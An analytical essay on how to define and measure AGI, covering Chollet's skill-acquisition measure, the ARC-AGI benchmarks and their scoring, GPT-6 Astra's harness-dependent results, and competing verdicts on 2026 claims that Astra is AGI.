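Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn it. A machine may have acquired the skill differently, and Chollet describes two ways developers can "buy" it.

Developers can build knowledge of a task into a program. An engineer might study one kind of IQ puzzle, work out the solution and write a program that applies it. The program gets full marks, but the intelligence was the engineer's. Chollet thinks the program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof.

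Developers can also add training data. For example, a program could store millions of situations from a video game, each with a good move, and handle a new situation by copying the move from the most similar one. With enough stored situations, it could play any video game well, but it would be no better at anything unlike those situations. Chollet's real example is OpenAI Five, which trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of the video game Dota 2 and beat top players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions found within days reliable ways to win. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

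Chollet concludes that no task can demonstrate intelligence in a machine unless the task is to learn a broad range of new tasks. This objection goes further than the complaint that the bar exam samples too little of a lawyer's work, because even an exam that covered all of that work would not measure how the system acquired the ability to do it.

### Skill-acquisition efficiency

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, given its priors, its experience and the tasks' generalization difficulty. *Priors* are what the system already knows about a task before it starts learning. *Experience* is the relevant new information it receives while learning. *Generalization difficulty* is how much the test differs from the practice.

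To generalise, a system sometimes has to keep more than the simplest summary of what it has seen. For example, a learner might see two points on a number line, −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". The shortest rule that fits is that positive numbers are "true" and negative numbers are "false", but this rule fails on a test point at −0.1, which is labelled "true". A learner that remembered both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right.

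Chollet turns this into a formula by measuring the length of programs. Let S be the shortest program that does well enough on the test, and T the shortest program that does as well as possible on the practice examples. H(S) is the length of S, and H(S | T) is the length of the shortest program that turns T into S. Then

generalization difficulty = H(S | T) / H(S)

This is 0 if the practice solution already works on the test, and close to 1 if it hardly helps. In the version he uses to define intelligence, the program that produces S can also draw on everything in the system before it started learning, including whatever its developers put there. If they built in the answer, the difficulty drops to zero. He measures priors and experience on the same scale, as information about S divided by H(S). Each task then contributes roughly

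skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

and a system's intelligence is the average over all the tasks, weighted by how much people value them.

Suppose two learners reach the same skill, 1, on a task with a difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.2. The quick learner absorbs each lesson the first time, and its experience totals 0.6. The slow learner needs many repetitions, and each one from which it still learns something adds to its experience, which totals 2.2. The quick learner scores 0.5 / 0.8, or about 0.63, and the slow one 0.5 / 2.4, or about 0.21. Both would get the same mark on an exam, but by Chollet's measure the quick learner is three times as intelligent on this task.

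Under Chollet's definition, a system that could already do every job in the economy but could learn nothing more would score close to zero. It might still meet the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires only that a system outperform people at valuable work. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a response to Chollet written as a dialogue, treats efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but questions whether the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to it. Chollet offers his definition as a guide for research and doesn't claim that it is the only valid one.

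Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real system, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. Chollet therefore tried to control them through the test's design. If every solver needs the same basic knowledge and gets the same few examples, differences in their scores should mostly reflect how well they learn.

### Puzzles that need only basic knowledge

In each ARC-AGI-1 task, the solver sees about three pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. In one task, a diagonal line runs across the grid until it hits a red obstacle and bounces off. The solver has to work this out from the examples, then extend the line in the new grid and bounce it off the obstacles there. The solver chooses the size of the answer grid and the colour of every cell, and a single wrong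 cell makes the answer wrong. It gets three attempts, and its score is the percentage of tasks it solves.

The puzzles rely on what psychologists call core knowledge, which people have from birth or acquire very early. It includes the ideas that objects persist and can touch, that some things pursue goals, that small numbers of things can be counted, and that shapes have symmetry and an inside and outside. The tasks need no language or facts about the world. People wrote most of them by hand, because a developer could reverse-engineer a puzzle-generating program and use it to produce unlimited practice material. Chollet kept 200 of the original 1,000 tasks private so that neither a system nor its developers could prepare for those specific tasks.

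Chollet found that a typical person could solve most of the tasks without practice, but his evidence was weak, because it showed only that at least one of three people with high IQs had solved each task. He also admitted that he had not established the test's validity, since nobody knew whether a good score predicted success at anything else. Another weakness was the all-or-nothing format, and he suggested letting solvers experiment and counting how much feedback they needed before they got the rule right.

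The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks and their competitions. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small video games with no instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules, decide what the goal might be and plan how to reach it. The designers avoided numbers, letters and conventions such as green for "go". To check that two games were really different, they looked at whether one program could solve both while being at least 50 percent shorter than two separate solutions.

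Of the 135 games, 25 are public. Another 55 are semi-private and are used to test commercial models that run on their developers' computers. The remaining 55 are fully private and are used for a competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

The foundation tested candidate games on 486 members of the public in San Francisco, with ten people trying each game. A game qualified if at least two of them completed every level. The claim that humans can solve 100 percent of ARC-AGI-3 is therefore about people as a group, and doesn't mean that a typical person can solve every game. It also doesn't support Alberto's statement in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that people reliably score above 90 percent.

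### One level and its score

One public game is code-named ls20. The solver receives a picture of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and is told only that it is playing a game and should win. The first level is a simple maze. The solver doesn't know which patch of colour it controls, so it might press a direction key and see what moves. Stepping on a switch can change an icon on the far side of the screen, so a player who looks only at nearby cells would miss the connection. Someone pressing keys at random would win this level about once in 355 attempts.

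Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on a level that a good human player finishes in about ten actions, presenting the grid in different ways. When the model received the cells as rows of numbers, it used 200 to 300 actions and never reached the goal. When it received a picture, it finished in 12 to 24 actions, or in six if it could also write search programs.

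The score for a level compares the solver's actions, a, with the human baseline, h:

level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 115 percent

With a baseline of ten actions, a solver that took 12 would score 69 percent, and one that took 24 would score 17 percent. Six actions would earn the maximum. Extra moves lower the score sharply because the formula squares the ratio, but thinking does not lower it, since the formula counts only moves that affect the game. To save money, the foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, when the level would be worth only 4 percent.

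Later levels count for more because they combine what the player has learned in earlier ones. In a six-level game, the weights run from 1 to 6 and add up to 21. If a solver matches the human baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and fails the fifth, its score is

(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 21 = 33 percent

It has completed two-thirds of the levels but earned a third of the marks. The game score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so playing the easy levels very well can't make up for failing the hard ones. The benchmark score is the average over all the games.

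Scores depend on which human players the foundation uses as the baseline. At the launch in March 2026, the baseline was the second-best of ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. By April the foundation was ranking the people who had completed each level and using someone near the middle. The ranking excludes people who gave up, so a score of 100 percent means matching the efficiency of people who succeeded.

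### How the three versions fell

| Version | Released | Human result | Early AI result | Later AI result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | most tasks, without practice | about 20% (2020) | 97.5% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | people solved every task | 24% (2025) | 90.4% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | at least two people in ten completed each game | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

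The early results for the first two versions come from competitions that limited computing power, so they understate what the best systems of the time might have done. The human results are not average scores.

The first version, ARC-AGI-1, remained difficult for AI systems the longest. The winner of a 2020 competition searched through huge numbers of possible programs and solved about 20 percent of the private tasks. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmarks, reports that most approaches stayed below 20 percent until 2024. Language models became much larger in those years, but size alone hardly improved their scores. In the 2024 competition, a system that kept training during the test reached 53.5 percent. That December, OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, made what the foundation calls a breakthrough.

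ARC-AGI-2 kept the grids but required several steps of reasoning. The foundation tested the new tasks on more than 400 people, who took about 300 seconds per task, compared with 30 for the first version. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24 percent. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

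When ARC-AGI-3 came out, every leading model scored below 1 percent on the semi-private games. GPT-5.5 then scored 0.43 percent, Opus 4.8 scored 1.5 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent. Alberto remarked that if the trend continued, models would saturate the benchmark by the end of the year, and it would no longer distinguish the best ones. Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent in July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent under one set of conditions and 99.9 percent under another.

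Astra's figures had not changed when EconoTimes (2026) reported on the model on 28 October. In November Banwait reported a score of 16.53 in the competition, which uses hidden games. His system ran a freely available model on a single graphics processor for nine hours with no internet connection. An earlier prize-winning entry had scored 1.21. The competition scores are little evidence about Astra, which can't enter because its model isn't public.

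Banwait also lists several systems that scored between 95 and 100 percent on the public games, but their makers reported these scores themselves. The foundation warns that public scores are not a valid measure of progress towards AGI. To show this, it released a program that gets 100 percent on the public games by replaying human moves.

### What GPT-6 Astra remembered between moves

Astra's two scores come from different harnesses. A model playing ARC-AGI-3 receives a new request for each move. Under the standard harness, it can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. A person playing this way would forget their thinking after every move unless they had written it down. The other harness, the provider adapter, uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. These preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense the older parts of long conversations so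 that the model can keep using them.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at each level of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
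| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 34 points higher using the adapter with no reasoning effort than using the standard harness with maximum effort. The adapter also cost less at every setting. On games Astra solved under both harnesses, it used 49 percent fewer tokens with the adapter, presumably because it didn't have to keep working out the same things.

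The standard harness is used to compare models from different companies with the same minimal equipment, while the adapter is used to test how well a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with the adapter to Sol's 7.8 percent on the standard harness. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7 percent on the standard harness and Sol's 7.8 percent, which is still an eightfold improvement.

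In March the foundation had refused to use any harness for official scores because it held that a future AGI shouldn't need special help with new tasks. OpenAI objected in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official setup was holding Sol back. Sol scored 38.3 percent with its reasoning retained and its history condensed. Chollet, whose reply appears in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ruled out harnesses designed for the benchmark but accepted general settings that any customer can use, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

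Chollet's distinction is sensible. If a harness included hints about the games, the score would measure its designer's intelligence, whereas a memory that works for any task is part of the product people use. The human players could also remember their reasoning, so in this respect the adapter makes the test more like the one they took. But anyone who defined AGI as a score of 90 percent on ARC-AGI-3 would have to specify the harness, because Astra passes with one and fails with the other.

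ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency only by the number of actions taken. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. But its best run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games, while the foundation paid its human players about $13 per game before bonuses. Chollet's 2019 paper mentions that a definition could also include efficiency in computing power, time and energy.

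### Practice at the genre

The formula for ARC-AGI-3 also leaves out part of Chollet's definition, because it counts a solver's experience within a game but not the priors the solver brings. Suppose two models each finish a game in 50 actions, but the second has already practised on a million similar games. By Chollet's definition the second model is less intelligent, because it started with more relevant knowledge and the game was less new to it. On ARC-AGI-3 they get the same score. Keeping the games secret stops a model from memorising them, but a developer can still train a model to be good at that kind of game.

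The foundation believes that something like this happened to the first two versions, whether or not anyone intended it. A developer can repeatedly ask a model to invent puzzles in the same style, solve them and check the answers, then train on the successful reasoning. The foundation found a clue while testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2. The model received the puzzles as grids of numbers, with no mention of ARC-AGI or colours, but its reasoning included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours that ARC-AGI assigns to those numbers. This shows that the model had seen a good deal of ARC-AGI material, but not how much that raised its score.

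The evidence from ARC-AGI-3 is weaker. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public, so the company could have trained the model on similar games. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It did well on a game with common mechanics and wrote out the hidden rules before its first move. It did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on games of this genre, but his benchmark can't show what data Anthropic used.

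Even a benchmark designed around the ability to learn gave developers a target. ARC Prize calls Astra a major milestone but does not join others in publicly claiming that the model is an AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games are a small sample of those skills, and they have fixed rules and definite goals, which most of life lacks. ARC Prize says it made clear at the launch that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI. If so, it did not change its standard after seeing the result.

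The foundation says the series aims to measure the remaining gap between AI and people, and it expects to replace each version as systems improve. But if a high score never proves AGI and a new test always follows, the series can show only that a system is not yet an AGI. To avoid this, its designers would have to say in advance what result would make them stop making new tests.

### Did the models learn to learn?

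AI systems may also have beaten the tests because they acquired the ability that the tests measure. Practice on similar puzzles alone would not easily explain why they failed to beat ARC-AGI-1 for five years, even though its training tasks were public, and then succeeded when models learned to reason at length. The foundation credits these models with some fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. It had also expected models to need far more exploration than people even when they solved a game, but Astra's results contradicted this.

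Astra's notes also support this view. The model invented a compact notation for each game to record where objects were, how they interacted and which moves it planned. In a separate test where it could write code, it played a maze game with guards by writing one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict the patrols. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, as calling the model a step change in how efficiently it learns to solve new environments. A developer's launch announcement naturally includes praise, but Kamradt's organisation ran the tests on games that OpenAI hadn't seen.

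Low scores may also have hidden an existing ability. Sol's score rose from 7.8 to 38.3 percent without any change to the model. Banwait argues that perception is the main obstacle, because Gemini played well once it had a picture instead of numbers. The foundation disagrees because Opus 4.6, with the same numerical input, went from 0 to 97.1 percent on one game when it used a harness from Duke University, although it stayed at 0 on another. Banwait ran his comparison only once for each format, on an easy level, so it can't settle the disagreement. But both results show that a score near zero is poor evidence that a model can't learn.

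The two explanations can both be partly true, since practising puzzles may be how a model learns to learn, as it may be for a child. For a definition of AGI, the important question is how far the ability extends beyond the puzzles. To test this, Chollet proposed in 2019 that an independent examiner take a game the developers know, secretly design variants with different rules, and measure how much practice a system needs to master each one. A model that has acquired a general ability should need only a little more practice as the variants become stranger, while the performance of one that has mostly trained on the genre should drop sharply, as Opus 5's did on Ning's less familiar game.

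In a harder test, researchers could replace the puzzle games with invented office software or a simulated laboratory instrument unlike any real one, then compare how many attempts Astra, an older model and a group of people each need to become competent. If Astra's lead over the older model is about as large as it was on ARC-AGI-3, that would be good evidence of a general ability. If the lead mostly disappears, practice on similar puzzles is the better explanation for the ARC-AGI-3 result. Developers could provide the most direct evidence by disclosing how many ARC-like puzzles they used in training, or by training a second model without them and publishing both scores.

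## The claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Within four days, OpenAI's president and the head of its main chip supplier had both linked the model to the arrival of AGI.

### What Brockman and Huang said

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters at the launch that AGI "might be about this model" and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) quotes a stronger statement from him: "For me personally, I do think we're there." But he left people to decide whether Astra met their own definition, and Android Authority noted that he did not declare it an AGI on OpenAI's behalf. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing"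 and concludes that "AGI" has become a marketing term.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, reports that Brockman tied the new era to Astra's ability to use a computer as a person does, filling in forms and working through spreadsheets. He had once expected AGI to arrive all at once, but now thought it had come in pieces. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold", a prediction about opinion that only a survey could check.

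Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was blunter, writing on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived". He added that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, with 400,000 more coming. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that he was replying to the head of the company that built the data centre, and that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. Also on 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns.

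Huang had already announced AGI once that year. In March the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him how soon an AI could build a technology company worth $1 billion. Huang said that AGI had been achieved, then added that Fridman hadn't asked for the company to stay that valuable, according to Fortune (2026). Few AI researchers accept Fridman's test, but it gave Huang's March claim a stated standard. If AGI existed in March, Astra can't have brought it in September unless Huang had changed his standard in between, and he didn't say what the new one was.

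On 10 September the AGI Society, which publishes research on general intelligence, examined both claims in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) and found that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. The Next Web disagrees about Brockman and says he was using OpenAI's description of AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", but his quoted remarks don't include that phrase. Even if he had it in mind, the phrase doesn't specify which humans or which tasks.

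### How people answered

Gary Marcus replied to Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes his complaint that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". ARC Prize had already declined to call Astra an AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence was not there yet.

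The AGI Society collected the available evidence. OpenAI reported 97.6 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. Astra got 57.2 percent on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, 59.3 percent on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench. OpenAI also announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow, but a different, more capable model had produced it, and Astra only helped to formalise and check it. The AGI Society rightly warns against crediting one system with the combined achievements of several.

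Forrester, a consultancy, at least applied criteria it had published in August 2025, and concluded that Astra is a "competent" AGI. Those criteria are lenient, because the "competent" stage describes a system that works within a specific domain under close supervision, which is hard to reconcile with the word "general". Forrester also says that Astra is just over the threshold on only two of its three criteria, tool-building and self-learning, and calls the third, collaboration, the "thin leg".

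To judge the claim properly, we have to supply the definition that Brockman and Huang left out. The answer varies with the one chosen.

### Levels of performance

To be a Competent AGI on Google DeepMind's 2023 grid, a system must match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Astra's mathematics score suggests that it would easily meet this standard on hard problems with checkable answers. Its other scores are difficult to compare with the standard. Nobody can convert its 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0 into a percentile until skilled office workers attempt the same tasks. ARC-AGI-3 has human results, but they come from the general public, not from skilled adults.

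In *Do we already have AGI?*, written early in 2026 before Astra, Todd concluded that AI systems had not reached the Competent level. He thought they were still worse than almost all people at several things, such as organising anything that takes more than a couple of days, using websites reliably, dealing with someone who is trying to cheat them, and learning from experience over more than about a week. Astra's computer use may have closed the gap on websites. The launch scores provide little evidence either way about the other abilities, so the claim that Astra is a Competent AGI remains untested.

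### A cognitive profile

There appears to be no published result for Astra from Google DeepMind's ten-faculty procedure or from the AGI score of Hendrycks and colleagues.

Whether Astra counts as AGI most likely depends on its long-term memory. Forrester observes that Astra loses what it learns in the ARC-AGI-3 games when the run ends. If the same happens in other tasks, Astra would score zero for memory storage under the AGI score, as GPT-5 did, so its total could not exceed 90 percent.

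Brockman would reject that method. When Stratechery's interviewer suggested that AGI might require continuous learning, he answered that whether a system stores memories in its parameters or on a scratchpad is a detail. He cares about whether it can learn from its user and adapt. His answer matches the objection to banning notes from memory tests. Researchers could test Astra by giving it a scratchpad and a new user, then checking a month later what it had learned. Without such a test, Brockman's answer establishes only that Astra might meet his standard.

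### Learning new skills

The evidence that Astra is AGI is strongest under ARC Prize's definition, which requires a system to learn any human skill as efficiently as people do. Astra scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's memory features.

In April, before Astra, ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reported human results with the comment "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." By September, Astra had closed the gap with humans under one harness. ARC Prize's refusal to call Astra an AGI is consistent with the April comment if learning the games is necessary for AGI but not sufficient.

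ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, but Astra scored only 62.7 percent that way. TechRepublic reports that the average human tester scored 48 percent, so an ordinary person wouldn't "solve" the benchmark either. Compared with ordinary people, Astra passes this one test with both harnesses. Nobody has measured how efficiently it learns most other human skills, such as a new trade.

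A stricter version of the definition would count what Astra learned before the test. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than people have and would learn much better from it. Astra doesn't meet that standard, although Bach is asking for a system that learns more efficiently than people do.

### Economic work

The most relevant test of whether GPT-6 Astra meets OpenAI's charter definition of AGI would be GDPval, the company's own benchmark of economically valuable work, in which professionals compare a model's output with a human expert's. TechRepublic noticed that the launch materials left it out, though there may be an innocent reason.

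AutomationBench and Agents' Last Exam resemble jobs more than puzzle games do, and Astra scored 41.4 percent on the first and 59.3 percent on the second. These scores make it unlikely that Astra meets METR's stricter, expert-level definition, but they aren't a clear failure, because an expert might also miss many of the tasks.

Todd takes the charter to mean that, for almost any job, an employer would rather hire the AI than a person. He thought AI clearly fell short of this in early 2026. Goertzel, who has been using Astra, told Musser that it does only what he could do himself, but faster. That speed can be valuable to an employer, but it doesn't show that Astra could do Goertzel's job without him, which the charter's phrase "highly autonomous" seems to require.

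### The verdicts side by side

| Definition | Passes | Fails | Not tested | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging AGI (2023 grid) | broad range of tasks, as chatbots did in 2023 | – | – | passes |
| Competent AGI (2023 grid) | hard mathematics problems | – | most tasks, against skilled adults | not tested |
| Ten faculties (Google DeepMind, 2026) | – | – | all ten, against a human sample | not tested |
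| AGI score of 100 percent | – | – | all ten abilities | not tested; memory storage would probably fail |
| Any human skill, learned as efficiently (ARC Prize) | ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's memory features | solving ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness | skills outside the games | not tested as a whole |
| Most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | – | – | most jobs, against people | not tested |
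| Nearly all non-physical work at expert level (METR) | – | – | projects lasting months | not tested; would probably fail |

Astra passes overall only at a level that several chatbots had reached by 2023. A missing test result is not a failure, so Astra may still be better than the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks, but Huang had no way of knowing that when he posted.

### Lists of tests

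Some people avoid this uncertainty by defining AGI as a list of tests. Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, has asked since 2020 when developers will announce the first "weakly general" AI. A single system has to do four things:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver Loebner Prize, an award for chatbots;
- score at least 90 percent on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which asks what the pronouns in tricky sentences refer to;
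- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of an SAT college entrance exam from about 2015 to 2020, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The list lets forecasters agree on what would count as AGI even when they expect it at different dates. Bettors need that agreement even more, because they have to settle who pays.

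Metaculus's question was still open in July 2026, with a forecast of August 2028. Many of the tests it lists look easy for current systems. GPT-4.5 passed a Turing test in 2025, and GPT-4 scored above the 75th percentile on SAT mathematics in 2023. But the Loebner Prize has not been held for years, so somebody has to judge whether another Turing test qualifies. There also appears to be no published attempt by Astra at the Atari game under the question's rules.

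The limit of ten SAT exams is the most outdated condition. In 2020 it was a sensible guard against contamination, because researchers could still choose a small model's training data. Developers now train models on a large part of the internet, which contains far more than ten SAT exams, and they rarely publish the data. A model could answer every question correctly and still fail the condition, or it could meet the condition but nobody could confirm it. The forecast of 2028 may therefore be partly a forecast of when a developer will train a suitable model or when the administrators will relax the rule.

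A list that requires every item is especially vulnerable to items becoming impossible to check. Suppose that each item independently has a 10 percent chance of this, and that a system could pass all the others. The probability that the system can be shown to meet a list of four is then 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. If the rule were eight out of ten, the probability would be about 93 percent, because the system could still meet it when two items cannot be checked.

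Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, chose eight out of ten. Marcus and Brundage made a bet at 10:1 odds on what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. Their ten tasks are to:

1. follow a new film and explain its plot and characters;
2. do the same for a new novel;
3. write short biographies and obituaries without inventing anything;
4. learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours;
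5. write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases;
6. write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language;
7. write a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize;
8. write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar;
9. make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize;
10. turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can verify.

Marcus cited these criteria against Huang. Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games bear on the fourth task, and its work on the Navier–Stokes proof bears on the tenth. Nobody ran either task as the bet describes it. The judges do not appear to have ruled on Astra, and the bet has more than a year left, so nobody has won.

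The list is too hard, the opposite fault to Metaculus's. Winning requires completing eight of the ten tasks, and three are prize-level, so a system must complete at least one task that almost no human could. Readers of the bet objected that these tasks describe something closer to superintelligence, as does Forrester. One reader added that a system might produce a single clean legal brief by luck, since the terms don't say how often it must succeed. Completing eight tasks would be strong evidence of generality, as Marcus and Brundage intended, but failing to do so is weak evidence against AGI if AGI means matching ordinary people.

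### The argument that AGI is already here

The best case for AGI's existence predates Astra and doesn't depend on any list. In a 2026 article in *Nature*, Chen and colleagues argued that the leading language models already meet reasonable standards for general intelligence. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody observes general intelligence directly, even in people. We infer it from the range of things they can do, and no single test is decisive.
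2. The evidence comes in tiers, from ordinary conversation and schoolwork up to expert problems. Language models have passed tests at each tier, in many unrelated fields.
3. One could explain each success separately, by memorisation or special training. As the fields multiply and the tests get harder, that explanation needs more and more coincidences.
4. A general ability explains all the successes at once, so it is the better explanation.
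5. We don't need to know how the models came to have this ability, because performance should settle the question.

This approach uses test scores as evidence of AGI rather than as its definition, which avoids the usual mistake of test-based definitions. It also doesn't require perfection or expertise in every field, which no person has. To explain why such generality might arise, Agüera y Arcas told Musser that predicting the next word requires a great deal of knowledge about the world, so a system that masters language can then be asked to do almost anything.

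In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply that such claims confuse high benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world. They argue that developers can often game benchmarks and that flexibility has always been central to the idea of AGI. This is a fair challenge to the second step, but it would be more persuasive if they predicted which real tasks a high-scoring model will fail. The bet with Brundage includes some predictions of this kind.

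The revised text of *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (Subasioglu and Subasioglu, 2025) responds to the *Nature* article by criticizing the structure of its argument. It argues that a cascade of tests is only as valid as the tests in it. It also points out that a score depends on both the capacity to think and exposure to the material. A model may fail a test because its training data left out the subject, which doesn't show a lack of intelligence, or pass because the data covered the subject thoroughly.

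Passing several tests is much stronger evidence of general ability if the tests are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that a system with general ability has a 90 percent chance of passing each test, and one that has merely trained on similar material has a 60 percent chance. A single pass multiplies the odds in favour of general ability by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Ten independent passes multiply them by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, which would turn odds of 10 to 1 against into nearly 6 to 1 in favour. But if the tests are so alike that a system which passes one will pass them all, ten passes raise the odds only by a factor of 1.5.

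The strength of the argument therefore depends on how different the tests are. The number of tests can mislead, because a hundred exams in a hundred subjects may all share the same written format. Unfamiliar interactive games provide more independent evidence. Subasioglu and Subasioglu support their case with models' earlier low scores on ARC-AGI-2, but Claude Opus 5 has since passed 90 percent, so those scores no longer support it. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 have strengthened Chen and colleagues' position since they published it.

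They also reject the fifth step, arguing that a field that can't explain its systems' abilities doesn't know what to build next. That is a problem for engineers, but it doesn't show that the abilities are missing, any more than our ignorance about the brain shows that people aren't intelligent.

The argument is better support for the claim that Astra has general intelligence than for the claim that it is AGI in the sense of matching people across most cognitive tasks. A person with severe amnesia can be highly intelligent even though they forget each conversation, but they couldn't do most jobs unaided. If Astra has a similar memory deficit, Chen and colleagues could be right about its intelligence even though it couldn't replace an employer's staff.

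Todd has a practical objection to using the term AGI this early. People care about AGI because a system that could do almost everything humans do might transform the economy and science. If current models are called AGI and life goes on much as before, the public may conclude that AGI was never a big deal. He wants to keep the term for systems he thinks deserve a warning. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the stock market was indifferent to Huang's announcement, the sort of reaction Todd had in mind.

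### Who gets to decide

Since the same evidence produces different verdicts, it matters who chose the definition. J. E. Aguilera Briones built a procedure for checking this in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, dated June 2026. The user first asks what a definition counts as an achievement, such as doing tasks, replacing workers or learning efficiently. The next step is to rate the definition on five criteria for how well it could settle a public dispute. Then comes an audit:

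- Who wrote the definition?
- Who gains from a particular verdict?
- Who certifies that a system has met it, and can outsiders verify the result?
- Who may revise it?

Aguilera Briones compares a definition of AGI written by a company with a stake in the outcome to a safety standard written by the firm it regulates. The standard may be technically sound, but others have reason to want a second opinion.

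He applied the procedure to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He could certify the claim only under definitions based on task performance. He could not certify it under definitions based on levels, psychological abilities or efficient learning, and he could not judge it under economic definitions without evidence that AI had replaced workers. He used sources from 2024 and 2025, so these results aren't about Astra.

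Huang's post does badly in such an audit, though he could still be right. He wrote the claim, his company sells the chips, and he named neither a certifier nor a definition that anyone could revise. Brockman also has an obvious interest, but he left the decision to other people. Marcus has a stake too, as a well-known sceptic with a bet on the outcome. But he and Brundage took opposite sides, agreed the tasks in advance and left the ruling to judges, so neither can declare himself the winner.

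The audit questions are useful even without the ratings, which need more support. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, sorted them into families and scored them all himself. He acknowledges that independent users still have to apply the procedure to cases he didn't choose. If several people rated the same definitions separately and disagreed widely, that would suggest the ratings depend more on the rater than on the definition.

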